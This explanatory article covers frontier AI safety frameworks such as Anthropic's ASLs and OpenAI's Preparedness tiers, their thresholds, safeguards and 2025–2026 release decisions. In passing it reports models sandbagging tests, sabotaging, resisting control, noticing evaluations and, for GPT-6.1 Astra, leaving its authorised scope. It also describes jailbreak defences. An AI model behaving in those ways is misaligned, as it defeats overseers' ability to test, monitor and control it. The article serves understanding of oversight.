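# Tiered safety frameworks for frontier AI and their adoption in government regulation

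## What is a tiered safety framework, and where did the idea come from?

A tiered safety framework is a public document in which a developer of advanced AI models sorts dangerous abilities into levels and states what protection each level requires. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. No law required these documents when the companies first wrote them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

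### The parts of a framework

Anthropic credits the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme with an example about biological weapons. That example is still the easiest way to learn the vocabulary.

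A capability threshold is a described ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to have stronger safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk. One example is the ability to walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. For that threshold, METR asked for two safeguards. The developer has to stop everyone, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, whether by monitoring, restricting use or training the model to refuse. It also has to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The first safeguard does little without the second, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it until it no longer refuses. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. One that could not secure the weights would have to avoid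 building further models of that kind until it could.

A promise of this form is an if-then commitment. Anthropic's chief executive described it to governments in roughly those words in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023). He said that if a system shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. Such commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise. Someone who expects a catastrophe gets a halt if the dangerous ability appears, and someone who thinks the worry is premature gives up very little unless it does. METR made this argument on the condition that tests for dangerous abilities are accurate, and conceded that the science of such tests was very new.

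Much of the testing concerns CBRN weapons, which is short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A chemistry textbook also contains dangerous facts, so the mere presence of such facts in a model's answers settles nothing. What developers try to measure is uplift: how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives a clear example in its original four-step scale for CBRN risk:

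- **Low:** the model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- **Medium:** it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat.
- **High:** it does the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat.
- **Critical:** it lets anyone at all make a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or, once connected to equipment, carries out the whole process without human help.

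Anthropic (2023) compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. If it had included them, each company could have excused a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's, and the standard would have weakened with each release.

Developers report the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder.

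Laws often begin from a cruder measure, the compute threshold, which is a cut-off based on the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can estimate that figure before anyone has tested the model. But as Amodei said in the same 2023 speech, more computation predictably makes models better in general, while it is very hard to predict when a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, will arrive. A government can therefore use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but someone has to test those models to find out what they can do.

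### A scheme from the microbiology laboratory

Anthropic based its levels on the four biosafety levels used in American laboratories that handle microbes. Each biosafety level keeps the precautions of the one below it and adds more. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses examples to explain the levels to new laboratory staff. Level 1 is for microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, such as a harmless strain of *E. coli*, and staff can work at an ordinary bench. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, and staff routinely wear coats and gloves. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the protective equipment includes respirators. Level 4 is for exotic agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which frequently cause fatal infections. Staff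 wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gas-tight cabinets. The world has only a small number of level 4 laboratories.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) took over the numbering and the principle that safeguards accumulate. In the version of September 2023 they looked like this:

| Level | Dangerous abilities | Protection of the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
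| ASL-1 | Obviously none that could cause a catastrophe: a language model from 2018, a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs only, such as bioweapon information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers | A published model card, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than without language models, or a low level of autonomy | Criminals and terrorists unlikely to succeed in theft; states only at significant expense | Automated detection of misuse, deadlines for answering tricks that defeat the refusals, intensive attack by expert testers |
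| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought that competing models probably belonged there too. A model would count as ASL-3 even if the dangerous ability appeared only after further training at less than 1% of the original training cost, because a customer or a thief might be able to pay for that training. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, but it dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

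The analogy with biological laboratories holds best for what Anthropic called containment, the danger that comes from merely possessing a model that might escape or be stolen, because laboratories face the same problem with pathogens. It holds much less well for deployment, since AI companies make their money by selling access to their models, whereas laboratories don't sell access to Ebola. Anthropic itself pointed to another difference. A safety officer can look up how Ebola spreads, but nobody in 2023 had built an ASL-4 model. The company compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore specified only the levels it could picture and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

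Borrowing the biosafety numbering also made the terms confusing. A biosafety level is a set of precautions, and according to a footnote in the first policy, so primarily is an ASL. But the footnote also allows "ASL-3 model" as shorthand, and the main text defines ASL-2 as a class of models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) cleared this up by using the term "ASL Standards" for sets of technical and operational measures. Strictly, then, ASL-3 refers to the safeguards a company applies to a model, and "ASL-3 model" is the older shorthand.

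CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* specifies the American biosafety levels. The manual was first published in 1984 and is still advisory. Its foreword says it is not intended as regulation but acknowledges that some people may use it that way.

### What Anthropic wanted from it

Anthropic (2026) recalls that it wanted the policy to act as a "forcing function" within the company, getting safeguards ready in time by making them a requirement for launching and training models. It also wanted the policy to be a template for other companies and eventually for law. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which competitors would try to outdo one another on safeguards. It also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, this would provide evidence to help persuade other companies and governments to act.

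Documents from 2023 support Anthropic's later account of its motives, which deserves some caution because the company wrote it two and a half years afterward to justify a rewrite. Anthropic's launch announcement already presented the threat of a pause as an incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would unlock further progress, and it offered the policy as inspiration to policymakers and other firms. Amodei told the summit that a missed safety deadline should directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products. He added that several teams had already needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. He called such policies a "prototype" for regulation but said he did not want Anthropic's text written literally into statute.

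METR had similar hopes but was more worried about them. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and saw the frameworks as a way for companies to practice working out which tests to run, and how often, before regulators had to decide the same questions. It thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. A month after publication, METR revised its text because readers worried that it was presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

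### How the idea spread

By the time METR published its explanation in late September 2023, a California state senator and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had already spoken of responsible scaling. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which acknowledged the earlier policies. It tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, the week before a summit in Seoul where more companies promised to write frameworks. The framework set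 thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. Most of the other frameworks came out in 2025. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by that November: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Williams and Freund also counted 12 in March 2026.

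Bengio and colleagues found that the documents usually include tests, capability thresholds, protection of the weights and a list of possible responses, but vary in scope and detail. They also change often. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, so a claim about what it requires is of limited use without a date.

### Three kinds of tier

The word "tier" is confusing because people in this field use it for three different things. In a safety framework, tiers rank what a model can do, regardless of who uses it.

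Tiers of customer access rank people, but they can be one of the safeguards that a tiered safety framework calls for, which is probably why the two are so easy to mix up. For example, in an entry from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) included a "tiered access system" in its plans for ASL-3 safeguards. The general public would get the model with the standard filters, while a partner with a good reason, such as safety testing, could ask for adjusted ones. Before agreeing, the company would look into the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work.

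Most of the EU AI Act ranks uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, requires disclosure when people are talking to a chatbot, and leaves most other software alone. The compute threshold belongs to the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. A single model can fall under all three schemes. If it could help a novice make a pathogen, its developer's framework would require strong safeguards. A vaccine laboratory might get a version with looser filters after vetting. An employer in Lyon who used the same model to rank job applications would have a high-risk system under the Act, regardless of the model's capabilities in biology.

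## How do the tiers work, and how do they differ between developers?

The frameworks describe roughly the same process in different terms. A developer chooses a kind of risk and describes the ability that would make a model dangerous in that way. It then tests its models, judges whether any has that ability, puts safeguards in place, decides about release and reports publicly on what it did. Outsiders may help with the tests or comment on the results, but the company makes the decisions. The frameworks differ most in how they word the capability thresholds and how precisely they specify the safeguards.

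### The cycle, step by step

The cycle begins with a list of risks to track. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with a world without the model, and either too sudden to contain or impossible to undo. Risks that fall short go on a separate list for research. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that list includes nuclear and radiological weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but has since removed it from the framework.

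These choices matter because a risk that isn't on the list has no threshold for a model to cross. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined 12 frameworks and found that most had hardly any process for spotting dangers outside the predefined categories.

A developer can define a threshold by what a model can do or by what would happen in the world as a result. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that in cybersecurity OpenAI describes the ability and Google DeepMind describes the result. OpenAI asks, for example, whether a model can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind asks whether it gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's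 threshold, perhaps because few attackers can get access to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the thresholds. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors.

A company's own specialists do most of the testing. Anthropic's first policy specified some tests in advance. The company stopped doing this in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, it asked for a positive case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. A model's failure on a test means little unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step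 or taking the best of several attempts.

OpenAI's Preparedness team used to assess the most serious risks. iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company dissolved the team in late July 2026 and split its biological and cyber work among other groups. OpenAI's framework stayed in force.

The threshold is written in words and the test results are mostly numbers, so someone has to judge whether the results meet the threshold. At Anthropic, experts draft the assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides, while a board committee oversees the process. The judgement can rest on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*,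 quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met on the basis of "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card that put its newest model below the same threshold, though with some uncertainty.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because a sufficiently capable model can do damage while still inside the laboratory.

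At Anthropic, the people who judge the risk also decide about release, and they inform the board and the Trust afterwards. But the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar dangers. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in most frameworks who has the final decision or a veto.

In the last step, developers publish a system card with each major model. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It publishes a redacted version and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has already reported on.

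### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. Its core is a table that sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. In condensed form:

| Threshold | What the models could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep up its ASL-3 protections or better: filters, vetted exemptions, constant attempts to break the filters, security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe, whether through the product or with stolen weights |
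| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument, strong enough to cover well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
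| Automated research | Replace the company's researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' tendencies, externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, thieves, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

A system is "misaligned" if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly at level 4 of a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable state hackers, except their top-priority operations.

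The two columns exist because Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard even if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore plans what it expects to achieve regardless of what others do, and campaigns for the rest. The gap between the columns is wider for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations on known weapons and misaligned systems. It makes no such prediction about novel weapons, and for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in good practice.

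Even so, the company's plans can be quite concrete. Hundreds of outsiders take part in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding ways around its filters, and one plan was to get better at this than they are. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. It had built an automated attack system and made its own comparison between that system and several months of bounties on its biological weapons filters.

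Anthropic has had the most trouble with the automated research threshold. Its models could meet it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They could also meet it if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

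The February 2026 wording did not make clear whether Anthropic meant a doubling of progress or of researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is a much weaker condition, because twice the effort rarely yields twice the results. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress, and in July it revised the wording again to exclude a case where AI tools merely make up for a slowdown from other causes. The threshold is supposed to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, but Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

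Cybersecurity has no row in the table. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and the 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, as Anterola and colleagues note, but the policy doesn't commit it to any particular safeguard based on the results. This gap is surprising, given how seriously Anthropic takes these abilities.

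### OpenAI's two levels and the missing rewrite

OpenAI uses High for a model that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical for one that could create unprecedented ways of causing it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote this in September 2026, when it first rated a model Critical.

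OpenAI's framework was not quite ready for that moment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, had complained that version 2 said little about how sure OpenAI needed to be that its safeguards worked, and that the company had yet to figure out its response to Critical abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and promised to "evolve" the document to bring together safeguards for training and release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the change to OpenAI's models approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

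Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still seems to be the latest edition as of early December 2026, but OpenAI has published parts of its new thinking elsewhere. In September it issued guidelines for the safety documentation it now wants before any large training run in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges the safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. In May, OpenAI (2026) had also introduced a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe, but it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

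On 30 November OpenAI proposed a different sort of threshold for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, and that the limits could loosen as safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the shared metrics. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but like a compute threshold it tracks general ability rather than any particular danger.

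### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, they cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the acceleration of AI research. The framework also deals with models that might resist human control. Manipulation is the most distinctive entry, as OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own framework a few months earlier. Google DeepMind's "early warning evaluations" have alert thresholds set below each CCL to give the company time to respond. Once a model reaches a CCL for misuse, an internal governance body has to accept a written safety argument before general release.

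In its February 2025 framework, Meta first lists catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. It then describes how somebody might bring each one about and asks what a model would contribute. If the model would significantly help with the plan but not enable it by itself, the risk is high, and Meta keeps the model in-house until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the plan, the risk is critical, and Meta stops development. The critical tier is hard to reach, because a model that only matches what is already available elsewhere would presumably not count as "uniquely" enabling the plan.

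xAI took the opposite approach in August 2025 and committed itself to numbers. One target was that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Another was that they should lie less than half the time on a public honesty test. An outsider can check figures like these, which is more than one can say of most thresholds in this field. But a refusal rate describes the safeguards. It doesn't reveal what the model could do for somebody who got past them, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass the honesty test.

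The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that trains its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It has "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Models below the yellow lines can be deployed normally, those between the yellow and red lines need tighter controls, and crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment. The basic idea is the same as in the American frameworks, but the early warning is a separate tier, whereas Google DeepMind builds it into its tests.

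### From lists of controls to written arguments

Anthropic originally attached a list of measures to each ASL, but moved away from that design in stages. In 2024 it replaced some of the specific measures with descriptions of the result they should achieve. It also dropped some fixed testing rules, including one that required a sixfold safety margin between the model under test and the danger point, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 2.2, from May 2025, still relied on ASL Standards. The February 2026 rewrite kept the term only for safeguards already in place.

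For future models, Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument must cover, because it found lists of controls "overly rigid". A list written in 2023 fixes the protections before anyone has seen the model or the attacks it will face. A company could comply with the list in full and still be unsafe because the list omits something necessary, or its staff could spend months on measures that add nothing.

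Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and developers in other dangerous industries have to make them too. Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three kinds in its chapter on misaligned models. The chapter's argument consists of eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that the expected harm from the bad tendencies it knows about is low, and that severe hidden tendencies are very unlikely. It then argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably catch much of what it had missed.

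The argument is weakest for a hidden flaw that runs through a model's whole behaviour. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would stop catastrophic harm from such a flaw, compared with "likely" for known problems. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that no such flaw exists, which a list of controls would not have revealed. The chapter also lists its limitations, including that models may notice when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes they do.

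OpenAI is also moving toward safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. New abilities keep appearing and are hard to predict. The company was working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

But an outsider can check a list of required safeguards far more easily than an argument that catastrophic risk is low. Anyone with access can find out whether two employees must approve each request for the model weights. Assessing the argument requires the evidence behind it and enough expertise to notice what is missing. Anthropic recognises part of this problem, warning that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

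There has been one good trial of outside review of a developer's risk report. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data, interviews with staff and a private version of its August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated how much AI research was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

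However, readers cannot fully follow METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's work. The reason for them is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could undermine safety. Still, the public has to trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR takes no payment for these assessments and was free to disagree, but the public still cannot fully evaluate the argument for itself.

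### One ability under several frameworks

The differences between developers are easiest to see in their thresholds for helping a person with basic training make a biological weapon. All the larger developers consider this ability dangerous, and their thresholds are worded similarly, but they measure that help against different baselines.

| Developer | Whom the model would help | How the developer measures the help | What it requires |
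|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly", for a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections or better |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
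| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A safety argument that the governance body accepts, and security for the weights |
| Meta, high risk | Actors with low to moderate skill | Significant help towards a listed catastrophe, short of enabling it | No release until Meta has reduced the risk |

Suppose a model raises a biology graduate's chance of succeeding from 1% to 3%. Under OpenAI's wording this may well count, because the novice is three times as likely to succeed as with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind would also have to consider how many people might try and how much damage a success would do. At Anthropic the answer depends on whether two percentage points is "significant", a word it does not define. Meta would probably call the risk high but not critical, because the graduate still fails 97 times in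 100. xAI's target concerns how often the model refuses, so it would not settle the matter.

OpenAI's comparison uses a fixed date, which keeps newer models out of the baseline. In 2023, Anthropic similarly left other companies' language models out of its baseline. Its current policy names a date only for novel weapons, where it compares a model's help with what people could do with nothing better than the AI models of 2023.

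The companies' tests for this ability are more alike than their thresholds. The companies question the model about the practical difficulties of laboratory work, ask specialists to judge its advice, and sometimes run trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. These tests measure only parts of the task, so developers have to infer whether someone could actually make a weapon with the model's help.

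The developers also use similar safeguards: training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, loosening rules for vetted researchers, and protecting the model weights. They differ in how much of this they fix in advance. Anthropic names its present protections and promises not to weaken them. OpenAI commits to making the risk sufficiently small, but keeps some freedom over how to do this and the freedom to decide what "sufficiently" means.

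### Could there be a common threshold?

METR has counted the elements that 12 companies' policies share. According to Anterola and colleagues, the 2025 count found that nine policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and nine set how often the company should run its tests. Eight had conditions for halting development, and all 12 had some accountability mechanism. These figures predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, which made its commitments to delay development depend on what competitors do. They also cover only whether an element is present, so a firm promise and a vague one count the same. METR cautioned that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk.

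Anterola and colleagues want to go further and give all frontier developers the same minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, though companies could still set stricter ones. Currently, two companies can claim to keep similar commitments while one uses a much weaker threshold, and outsiders have no good way to compare them. The company with the stricter threshold then comes under pressure to relax it.

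For misuse, the paper's common currency is expected harm per year. For each type of attack, one multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them work, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The method then multiplies this added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for vetted access, and possibly higher for freely downloadable weights, since anybody can strip out their safeguards. If the factor for vetted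 access were 0.2, the added harm would fall to $25 million. A dangerous ability might thus be tolerable under one form of release but not another, a distinction that thresholds based on ability alone don't capture.

The chance of success needs a separate model because a cyberattack has several stages and all of them have to work. The model multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage. For an attack with five stages, raising the success rate of each stage from 80% to 90% nearly doubles the overall chance of success, from about 33% to 59%. Getting into the network is different because the attacker can choose between, say, a deceptive email and a software flaw, and needs only one of them to work.

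In cybersecurity, according to the paper, OpenAI's High tier and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common floor at that level looks feasible. The paper sees no prospect of one for OpenAI's Critical tier, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent. Even the feasible floor rests on uncertain estimates. The paper puts worldwide damage from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound. The success rates, the division of attacks into types and the values for each form of release are the paper's own illustrative assumptions, so regulators could adopt the formula but should not yet adopt the figures.

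The paper proposes no number for biological weapons because the public evidence is too thin. Instead, it uses the formula to identify which evidence is missing. This is awkward for the frameworks, since developers have used biological weapons from the beginning to explain how thresholds work. If nobody can estimate the expected harm, a developer that declares its remaining risk acceptable is relying on expert judgement, however precise its threshold may sound.

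The paper's approach works better for automated research. It sets aside particular harms and instead measures the speed of AI progress to see whether a new model breaks the normal trend. In the paper's view, a floor of this kind already covers the language of all three leading companies. But Anthropic's experience suggests that the wording is only part of the difficulty. The company had to revise its definition twice within five months, and even with access to its internal data, METR could say only that it was "plausible" that the July models had crossed the early warning line.

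## What have developers done when a model reached a tier?

Since May 2025, when a model has reached a new tier, its developer has usually added filters and monitoring and then released it. In the early cases, the company could no longer rule out that the model had the dangerous ability, but had not shown that it did. The two decisions that held a model back most, on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, seem to have had little to do with tiers.

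| Date | Model | Finding | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution | Released to customers |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Released to customers |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Paying ChatGPT users first, full access for developers later |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI research threshold, with growing doubt | Released to customers |
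| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted for reasons outside the tiers | Selected partners only |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | In stages, with the strongest cyber abilities held back |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower chemical and biological threshold reached, higher one not | Released to customers |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved |

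### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before a verdict

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4. Its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need them because it was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. But it had improved on some tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic then decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whether or not it needed them, because the company wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice.

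Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside specialists who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 but had not decided whether the model needed ASL-3, and said it might move the model back to ASL-2 if not. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under ASL-2.

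The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic divided uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless, and generated artificial examples of each. It was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past all its defences, because making a weapon takes a long time and many steps, and an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly. It was much less concerned about someone extracting a single fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

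Anthropic also looked for jailbreaks that got past its classifiers. It used slower but more accurate systems to monitor conversations, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and watched the forums and black markets where people trade them. It planned to respond to each one it found by generating many variations of the attack and retraining the classifiers on them within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

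Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would either have to copy them out slowly or cause a conspicuous spike in traffic. The controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. Earlier that month, Anthropic had amended the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

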